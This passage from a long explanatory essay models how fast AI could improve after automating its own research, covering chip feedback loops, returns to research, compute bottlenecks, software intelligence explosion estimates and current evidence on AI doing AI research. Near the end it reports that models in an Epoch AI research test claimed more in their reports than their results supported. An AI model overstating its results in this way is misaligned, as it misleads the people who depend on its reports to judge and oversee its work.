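On the 30-month trend, the doublings would take 30 months, 15, 7.5 and so on, which add up to 60 months. This assumes that the AIs keep their old chips until compute per dollar has doubled and then replace them all at once. They could instead upgrade continuously. Let *C* be compute per dollar, equal to 1 when the AIs take over. Normally *C* grows by (ln 2 / 30) × *C* a month. If the AIs' thinking speed also rises in proportion to *C*, growth is *C* times as fast:

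d*C*/d*t* = (ln 2 / 30) × *C*²

The solution is *C* = 1 / (1 − *t* ln 2 / 30), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 30 / ln 2, or about 43 months.

| Compute per dollar | Months on the 30-month trend | Months if AIs upgrade after each doubling | Months if AIs upgrade continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30 | 30 | 21.6 |
| 4× | 60 | 45 | 32.5 |
| 8× | 90 | 52.5 | 37.9 |
| 16× | 120 | 56.3 | 40.6 |
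| 1,024× | 300 | 59.9 | 43.2 |

The two calculations differ only in how soon the AIs benefit from their own work. If they upgrade in steps, they think at human speed throughout the first doubling. If they upgrade continuously, they already think 1.5 times as fast when chips are 1.5 times as good, and the first doubling takes 21.6 months. That is 28 percent less time than with upgrades in steps, and every later doubling is shortened by the same percentage.

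Neither calculation is a forecast. No computer can perform infinitely many operations, so the equations must fail before the end date. They also assume that every doubling takes the same amount of work, and that experiments and factories speed up as much as thinking does. Yudkowsky (1998) said in *Re*, a reply to Hanson, that the passage illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation.

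Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, keeps the qualitative claim but drops the dates. He argues that researchers who run on computers should produce "a new Moore's Law bounded far below by the previous one", so the pace set by human researchers would be a lower bound on what the AIs achieve. In his extreme case, minds running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it is hard to believe that they would still take 18 months to produce the next generation of computers.

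### More researchers instead of faster ones

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published a similar model more than a decade earlier. In Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AIs don't get faster. Their owners spend a steady sum each year on more of them, and falling prices make each year's money go further. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending:

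d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

The first equation describes how spending enlarges the community, and the second how a larger community makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that a community of constant size halves the cost of computing every four years, so *A* is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173. If *R* is 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

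The equations reach infinity after about 4.6 years if *R* is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1 and 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long. If *R* is 0.1 and the halving time is 30 months instead of four years, the wait is about eight years. Solomonoff warned that an infinity in a scientific model usually means that the equations no longer apply. The paper instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years.

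### Using better computers and running on them

Chip designers already use computers, so the existing trend may include some of this feedback. In *Re*, another reply to Hanson, Sullivan (1998) objected that the designers were never "unenhanced", because they used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers different computers. He guesses that they might take 19 months to double chip speed instead of 18 if their machines were ten years out of date, and 17 if their machines came from ten years in the future. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. But the engineers would think at the same speed in either case. If they were programs, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

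The same essay considers a stall in which human engineers would need ten years to find the next breakthrough. Engineers running at 64 times human speed would find it in about eight weeks, but only if their instruments and robots also ran 64 times as fast. Otherwise, the speed of the equipment would limit their progress.

### When each doubling is harder than the last

Hanson's main objection was that the number of hardware researchers had grown over half a century without a matching fall in the doubling time. Hanson thought that doubling their number next year would not double the rate of progress. One explanation, which the calculations so far leave out, is that each doubling takes more work than the one before.

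Returns to research, written *r*, are the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *E* is all the effort so far and both quantities start at 1, then *C* = *E*<sup>*r*</sup>. To double *C*, researchers have to multiply *E* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the last. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed budget and their effort grows in proportion to *C*. They then work twice as fast after each doubling, and

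time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2.

This ratio is below 1, and growth accelerates, only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and growth is exponential. If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Months to reach 16× |
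|---|---|---|
| No increase in difficulty | 30, 15, 7.5, 3.8 | 56 |
| 5 | 30, 17.2, 9.9, 5.7 | 63 |
| 2 | 30, 21.2, 15, 10.6 | 77 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 30, 60, 120, 240 | 450 |

Yudkowsky recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested that progress might get harder at the same rate as computers got better at solving problems. That would require *r* to be exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason it should be.

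The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which divides the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start.

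This implies a high value of *r*, which favors acceleration. Transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled 4.2 times (log<sub>2</sub> 18). If cumulative effort grew at the same rate as yearly effort, *r* was about 5. Bloom and colleagues also counted researchers in other ways. A narrow count rose 8-fold, which would make *r* about 7, and Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, which would make it about 2.5.

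Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, notes that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling took more people than the first. In most fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, returns were much worse than in chips. Their figures imply an *r* of about 0.3 for the whole US economy.

The 18-fold increase also means that the 30-month trend came from a growing number of engineers, each working at constant speed. With *r* at 5 and no growth in research effort, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last, and 16-fold growth would take about 12.5 years instead of ten.

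Transistor counts may be the wrong measure of output, since buyers care about computing power. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a blog post, compares research spending with processor performance. Performance grew 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003, then 23 percent, and then 9 percent from 2011 to 2014. The research spending needed to double performance rose about 18 percent a year. Averaged over the three decades, these figures give an *r* of about 2. At the 2011 to 2014 growth rate, *r* would be about 0.5, too low for acceleration.

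These figures are for general-purpose processors, and the GPUs behind the 30-month trend kept improving faster. The spending is also adjusted for general inflation rather than researchers' wages, which makes the returns look a little worse than they were. An *r* between 2 and 5 seems reasonable for chips, but it could fall. It is also based on total research spending, part of which paid for equipment and materials, and AIs that think twice as fast would double the thinking but not those other inputs.

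### How long could the acceleration last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could keep accelerating until AI was many times as intelligent as people. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and even a better angler is left with the harder ones. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of improvement. Chips are also approaching physical limits. Their transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips are getting harder to power without overheating them.

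Rapid growth in the past is weak evidence that it will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted population growth to the same type of curve as the one that reaches infinity after 43 months, and predicted an infinite population in 2026. But the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

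Thorstad uses the figures from Bloom and colleagues against Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* that computing had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort was far from constant, but progress can accelerate even as each doubling gets harder. If *r* is 5, each doubling takes 15 percent more work than the last, so the decline in productivity that Thorstad describes does compound. But AIs that work twice as fast after each doubling would still finish each one much sooner than the one before.

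Eventually *r* will probably fall as transistors approach the size of atoms, and a defender of Thorstad could raise this in reply. Yudkowsky argues that it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just when AIs took over the research. If the difficulty rose later, the AIs would already have made the gains available before then.

The two sides are partly arguing about different amounts of growth. Thorstad disputes growth by many factors of ten, but accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Four doublings of compute per dollar in five or six years, instead of the ten years implied by the 30-month trend, would be a large speedup but not close to an explosion. Capability would also change less than compute if other tasks follow the pattern of chess ratings, as Thorstad says weather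 prediction does.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process such as chipmaking speeds up without limit and the last tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

### Factories, power and waiting

A new chip design doesn't speed up an AI's thinking until a factory has made the chip and someone has installed it. Before that, companies have to mine materials, build factories and fill them with specialised machines. The chips then need buildings, cooling and electricity. Faster thinking can improve the plans for all of this, but physical steps such as letting concrete set still take time.

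Yudkowsky suggests a rough test of whether thinking or equipment is holding a field back, which is whether the equipment sits idle while the researchers sleep. Most laboratories close at night, so their instruments aren't the main constraint. Observatories and particle accelerators book every minute, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still have to wait for a telescope. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and run day and night, so chipmaking seems closer to astronomy.

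Suppose that 12 of the 30 months in each doubling consist of physical work that can't go any faster, and that AIs halve the time the rest takes with each doubling. The doublings would take 30 months, 21, 16.5, 14.3 and so on, and would never take less than 12. Compute per dollar would grow about 128-fold in ten years, compared with 16-fold on the 30-month trend. If the physical work took 24 of the 30 months, four doublings would take nearly nine years, only slightly faster than the ten years on the trend.

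According to Epoch AI, companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses roughly as much electricity as a million US homes, in about two years. This construction time delays growth in computing power, but computing power can still double in less than two years because companies don't have to finish one data centre before they start a bigger one. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter already doubles every nine months.

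The delay matters a great deal when AI researchers have to wait to run on the chips they design. If the continuous calculation is changed so that the researchers always run on hardware two years behind their latest designs, they get no faster for the first two years. After four years, compute per dollar has grown 3.7-fold, compared with 3-fold on the 30-month trend. After six years, it has grown about 15-fold, compared with about 5-fold. Without the delay, the calculation gives infinite compute per dollar after 43 months. So even with a strong feedback loop, growth could look much like the 30-month trend for several years before becoming much faster.

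Yudkowsky no longer expects faster chips to drive an intelligence explosion, because chip factories take so long to build. An AI could improve sooner by rewriting its software or gaining access to more existing computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents evidence that feedback in software research could outweigh its diminishing returns.

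### A slow case in which robots come first

Unless software improvements are enough on their own, AIs may have to expand physical industry before their capabilities can grow much faster. The blog post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) sets out this case in detail. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

The first AGIs in this scenario write 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but learn slowly. They gain deep new skills only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks or months of computing. Removing human staff saves little time, because most of it is spent waiting for training to finish. More compute would shorten the wait, but by then the supply of chips is growing much more slowly, so the AGIs have to build a larger industry first.

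| Stage | Dates in the post |
|---|---|
| AI automates the building of new models and becomes a slow-learning AGI | 2028–2032 |
| AGIs make robots useful for most kinds of work | 2030–2034 |
| Robot-run industry can produce as much compute as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Ten yearly doublings of that industry allow about 1,000 times as much compute | 2044–2050 |

With 1,000 times as much compute, the AGIs could do centuries' worth of research in months, and the author expects them to find a design for superintelligence by 2050 at the latest. Even in this slow case, compute grows 1,000-fold within 16 to 18 years of AGI, compared with about 80- to 150-fold under the 30-month trend. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the post describes the total amount of compute and the trend describes its price. Most of the growth also comes at the end, after years of slow expansion.

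The author presents the scenario as an upper limit on how long takeoff could take, and gives 50 percent odds that takeoff will happen by 2032. Much of the delay depends on AGIs going a decade or more without finding a better way to learn. The author calls this "not too unlikely" and points out that people took more than 60 years to invent the transformer. A commenter replies that transformers would have been useless on earlier computers, so researchers weren't stuck for 60 years. AGIs would already have fast computers and could try far more ideas.

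The post also assumes that compute growth will slow from 2028 and further after 2032. The main constraint would be a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Transistors no longer shrink much, so making more computing power takes more of these machines. Critics in the comments expect manufacturers to respond to the shortage, and point to Nvidia's plans for better chips and to competition from Google and China. The supply of computing power is still growing fast, but that doesn't show whether the machines will run short after 2028.

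A third assumption is that investors wait until AGI has made robots profitable before building robot factories on a large scale. Several commenters expect investors to start earlier, as they did with data centres, which would bring the later dates forward by a few years.

The dates depend most on how fast robot-run industry can double. The post assumes one year, but the evidence for this is thin. One commenter says the robot industry has grown fivefold in 20 years to $50 billion a year, doubling about every 8.6 years. The commenter also cites optimistic forecasts of $2.5 trillion by 2035, which would require doubling about every 19 months. AGI would make robots far more useful, so past sales may be a poor guide, but even the optimistic forecasts imply slower doubling than the post assumes.

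Doubling every year would also be hard with today's construction times. If new plants took two years to build, the industry would always need three times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Robots that work day and night might build much faster than people. If the industry doubled only every two years, the 1,000-fold increase would arrive between 2054 and 2059, and if it doubled every 30 months, between 2059 and 2064.

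## When AI improves its own software

AI research has a faster feedback loop than chipmaking, because developers can run a better training method on the computers they already own, without building a factory. If AI does the research, each improved model can start looking for the next improvement as soon as it finishes training. Researchers call this possibility a software intelligence explosion, and the lower bound based on compute doubling time does not include it.

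The estimates of about three years to full automation and less than another year to superintelligence come from Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. The model combined this software loop with slower loops through chip research and rising investment, and it represented AI as taking over tasks gradually.

In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden published a model for Forethought in which compute stays fixed and only software improves. It starts when AI has taken over all AI research. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from compute and software together. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of progress means six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, ChatGPT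 came three years after GPT-2, and o3 came three years after ChatGPT.

### The first speed-up

The model begins with an AI company that replaces every researcher with 30 AIs of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company can then do 900 times as much thinking, but Forethought expects its software to improve only 2 to 32 times as fast as software did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The speedup is smaller than 900 times because some of the AIs would duplicate each other's work and all of them would share the same computers for experiments.

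The estimate draws on several rough methods. Five AI researchers were asked how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, which average out to about a tenfold speed-up of software. When they judged each source of improvement separately, the figure rose to 28. Another survey estimated a speed-up of 21, based on respondents' guess that people would work 40 percent slower with a tenth of the compute.

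A simple formula gives a 15-fold research speed-up. It assumes that thinking and experiments matter equally, so AIs that think 30 times as fast speed up research by a factor of √30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many AIs multiplies that by only 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought chose a median below most of these results because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. The wide range seems right to me, since nobody has managed a workforce like this and the surveys were small.

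Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in ability as well as efficiency. At eight times that pace, the first doubling would take about 11 days. If the faster pace held for a year, the company would get eight years' worth of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. Most of the progress in the median case therefore comes from the initial jump in pace and doesn't require further acceleration.

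### Would progress keep accelerating?

As with chips, the doublings get shorter only if returns to research, *r*, are above 1. Forethought uses a slightly different rule from the one for chips:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

The extra factor *p*, about 0.3 at the median settings, accounts for duplicated work and for the part of research that faster thinking can't speed up. With the median *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last, so the pace doubles only after 20 doublings. Forethought's range for *r* runs from 0.4, where each doubling takes 37 percent longer than the last, to 3.6, where each takes 14 percent less time.

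Software also can't improve forever, since no program will let a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. The model therefore lowers *r* after every doubling until *r* reaches zero at the limit. In the median case, progress speeds up at first and begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

Forethought reached its median of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate from image recognition, where software efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. It doubled this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training makes AI smarter as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run. It then lowered the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find the easy gains that come with larger computers. Finally, it cut the figure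 to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030.

Forethought assumed the true value could be up to three times higher or lower than its estimate, and spread the probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. About 58 percent of the probability falls above 1, which gives the roughly 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after the first jump. The result is sensitive to each adjustment. Without the doubling for smarter AI, the median would be about 0.6 and the chance of acceleration about 27 percent.

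### Can thinking replace experiments?

The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it, which takes compute. If a company has 900 times as much thinking but no more computers, most of its new researchers may end up waiting for results.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. A taxi firm that needs one driver per car has an elasticity of zero, because it can't replace drivers with cars however cheap cars become. A farm that can weed equally well by hand or by machine has a very high elasticity. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are called substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Inputs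 with an elasticity below 1 are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits output.

A standard formula shows how much depends on this number. Let *L* be thinking and *C* be compute for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. If the elasticity is σ, then

research effort = (½*L*<sup>*s*</sup> + ½*C*<sup>*s*</sup>)<sup>1/*s*</sup>, where *s* = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows what happens when *L* rises to 900 and *C* stays at 1. It leaves out duplicated work, which would lower the results.

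| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort | Most that unlimited thinking could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 8× | 16× |
| 1 | 30× | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 300× | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies also came to use far more compute per employee, as we would expect if they could easily replace people with compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58.

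The result reverses if you count experiments instead of compute and assume that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's best model. Those models have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu allowed for this and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

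An explosion is possible under the estimate that puts the elasticity above 1, provided research doesn't get harder too quickly. Under the estimate below 1, an explosion would require new ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that growth would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

I wouldn't put much weight on either number. They come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. The data on research compute are worse. Whitfill and Wu had a report that OpenAI's research compute was a third as large as its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took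 10 percent. That would make research compute nine times as large as training compute, though the definitions may differ. A constant error in the ratio would do little harm, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate near zero could be badly distorted.

That estimate also fits poorly with the history of the field. If research compute was always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never grew. With an elasticity of zero, its research effort wouldn't have grown either, however many people it hired. Yet algorithms kept improving quickly, so either the extra staff did help or improvements didn't get harder to find.

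Defenders of the software loop also expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment. The AIs could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and learn more from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at learning from small tests. If it were better, the supply of useful experiments would grow without new chips. But algorithms that help only at large scale would still need large tests.

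Forethought assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two estimates. At 0.8, its median speed-up of 8 would be barely possible even without duplicated work, and at 0.5 it would be impossible. At zero, the price of chips would again determine the rate of progress. A company with a fixed budget could double the number of experiments it runs only every 30 months, and if the experiments had to grow in size along with its best model, it might never be able to run more of them.

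### How strong is the loop today?

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI increases research effort, which improves algorithms further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop is already strong enough to speed up progress without more people or compute. This approach is meant to avoid guessing how a fully automated laboratory would behave. Progress accelerates if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads, after one pass through the loop, to a further improvement of more than 1 percent.

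The strength of the loop can be estimated by multiplying three numbers. The first, the return to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is 6.5, the number of points added to the Epoch Capabilities Index when effective compute is multiplied by *e* (about 2.7). The third, the increase in research effort from each extra point, is the hardest to measure. It has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent a point, for the product to exceed 1.

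Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point (4<sup>1/16</sup> = 1.09). A self-sustaining loop would have needed a gain of around tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

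This suggests the loop wasn't self-sustaining over that period, but the margin is small. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that were right and research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would be enough. The gain per point is probably rising too. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

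An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Suppose that two processes each use half of a program's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the program would still use half as much as before, and progress would then stop until someone improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts. They also think that AI could get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including some AI research, while improving more slowly at messier work. AGI would probably have fewer such gaps, but it might still improve unevenly.

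Tadepalli divides the loop differently, into the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of compute it needs for each one. An explosion requires fast progress on both. If AI needed very little compute but could never do some tasks, people would still have to do them, which would hold up the research. If it learned new tasks without needing less compute for each, the same amount of compute would have to cover more work.

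AI seems to be taking on new tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The evidence on efficiency is less clear. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. The return would be about 2 with the sixfold efficiency growth that Ho and colleagues estimated, but about 0.1 if only improvements that work equally well at every scale are counted.

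When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion. The share rose from zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the ranges are partly a matter of judgement. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so its results can't settle the dispute over whether thinking can replace experiments.

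### An AI equal to the whole field

*Why AI may not foom*, an older essay, forecasts much slower progress by comparing AI with the people it would replace. An AGI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined would do the same work as they do, so it should make progress at the same speed. Reaching that level wouldn't by itself cause a sudden acceleration.

The author supposes that AI research began in 2000 and produces such an AGI in 2080. Its software then contains 80 years of research, and in its first year the AGI adds one more, an improvement of 1.25 percent. The author assumes that smarter AI makes proportionally faster progress, so growth is exponential but very slow. Software takes about 55 years to double (the essay gives 58), 22 times as long as compute takes on the 30-month trend.

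When software research is slow, cheaper chips speed up overall progress a great deal, even in the essay's own model. In that model, doubling the hardware makes the AGI twice as intelligent, so it improves its software twice as fast. If its hardware doubled every 30 months, the first doubling of its software would take about ten years instead of 55, and the hardware would have grown 16-fold by then.

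The comparison with the whole field is useful, but the 80-year calculation is not, because it counts every year of research as the same amount of progress. Algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year. An AGI that only matched this pace would double efficiency every seven or eight months, about four times as often as compute per dollar doubles on the 30-month trend. The AGI might have to keep growing to maintain the pace, because the field has done so while hiring many more people. The owner could also run more copies than it takes to match the field.

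The essay's evidence from older software counts more strongly against a fast self-improvement loop. Improvements in compilers, the programs that translate programmers' code into instructions for a chip, made typical programs only 3.3 to 8.1 times as fast between about 1970 and 2001. That is a gain of roughly 4 to 7 percent a year, far slower than chips improved. The author suspects that compilers improve slowly because they have to handle so many different kinds of program. An AGI would also have to handle a wide variety of tasks, so its software might be hard to improve for the same reason.

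### One takeoff with fast and slow compute

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model simple enough to show how the software loop and the supply of compute work together. Gan uses it to study how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The model's takeoff begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so it doesn't cover quite the same period as the claim about growth after AGI.

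Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The pace of progress is research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute:

d*F*/d*t* = *b* × 10<sup>*F*</sup> × √*C*

Here *C* is research compute relative to the start, and 10<sup>*F*</sup> represents the software loop, which makes research ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the pace. Gan took the takeoff's length, 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed that compute doubles every six months. These assumptions require *b* to be about 0.0123, so the takeoff starts at a pace of 1.2 percent of the index a month.

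To see what slower hardware would do, keep the starting pace and let compute double every *D* months. Solving the equation gives a takeoff of

*T* = 2*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *A* × ln 2 / (2*D* × *b*)) months,

where *A* is 0.391 with the software loop. If research productivity stays at its starting level instead, *A* is 1. The table gives the results for Gan's six-month doublings, for 30-month doublings and for compute that doesn't grow at all.

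| | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 30 months | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up research | 18 months | 27 months | 32 months |
| No software loop | 30 months | 57 months | 81 months |

Slowing the growth of compute to the 30-month trend lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 27. Removing the software loop as well lengthens it to 57 months. With the loop, most of the progress comes late. On the 30-month trend, the first half of the index takes 21 months and the second half takes 6.

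The 30-month trend therefore adds little when the loop is strong, shortening the takeoff by less than five months compared with no growth in compute. Without the loop, it shortens the takeoff by 24 months, but this is still much less than the argument for a minimum pace implies. The pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so doubling compute every 30 months doubles the pace only every five years.

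These results depend on the fast start. Gan also considers a takeoff that lasts 36 months with six-month doublings, which requires a starting pace only about a quarter as high. With the software loop, that takeoff would last about 76 months on the 30-month trend and 121 months with fixed compute. Cheaper chips would shorten it by nearly four years because they would have much longer to improve before it ended.

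The model also assumes that smarter AI can make research ten times as productive whether or not compute grows. If the pace of research depends on experiments, the tenfold gain would shrink when compute is scarce, and the time on the 30-month trend would move from 27 months towards 57. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of when takeoff will happen, but the comparison shows that the software feedback loop affects the timing much more than the price of chips does.

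### AI in AI research today

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company hasn't published them task by task, so outsiders can't check the figure.

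A 26 percent share is also a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in a year is better evidence on the overall pace. METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The faster progress was on well-specified tasks, and METR attributed much of it to help from AI, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed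 most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Doubling the overall pace of progress may require software to improve more than twice as fast. If software used to provide half of all progress, as Forethought assumes, and compute growth didn't accelerate, software must now be improving three times as fast as before (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). That is already within Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for the jump after full automation. But METR's finding covers only tasks with clear goals, while Forethought's range covers software in general. If much of the gain comes before full automation, the later jump could also be smaller.

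Models have done less well in tests of independent research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models also claimed more in their reports than their results supported. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still didn't fully match it.

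This is only one research problem, and a model that fails at it could still greatly speed up a human team. But other tests with open-ended goals give similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which AI agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, an article from November 2026, five models fell short of the target on a set of 25 research problems. They had 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

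AI does much better when it can measure its own success. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system made a piece of code in the protein-prediction program AlphaFold run more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task thought the system used a similar strategy to the best humans but carried it out better. By contrast, people made some of the deepest contributions in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, including a new training method called Muon that cut the training time by 21 percent.

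If AI can make only the easy improvements to its software, it will make them quickly and then slow down, however many copies are working. The cycle of self-improvement would continue only if each new model could make harder improvements than the last. Epoch AI's test suggests this was still difficult in October 2026.

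## How growth could fall below the trend

If AI makes the easy improvements to its own software and then stalls, further growth depends mostly on cheaper hardware. The lower bound is meant for this case, but growth could still fall below it if chips improved more slowly, budgets shrank, people decided to slow down, or the extra compute went to something other than better AI.

### Slower progress in chips

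The 30-month trend describes past chips, and no law of nature guarantees that it will continue. Bostrom made the same point about Moore's law in 1998. He argued that it must eventually fail, because a given amount of matter can store and process only so much information, and that it probably couldn't predict much beyond the next 15 years. For dates after about 2012, forecasters would have to work out what was physically possible, but they couldn't determine from that when anyone would build it.

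In 1998, Bostrom expected silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007. Chipmakers found ways around the limit, as Bostrom thought they might, but progress slowed. Doubling every 18 months would have given roughly 1,000-fold growth in 15 years. From 2006 to 2021, GPU speed per dollar grew only about 70-fold, and ordinary processors improved less. An 18-month floor adopted in 1998 would have proved wrong within about a decade. A 30-month floor is more cautious, but it rests on the same kind of evidence.

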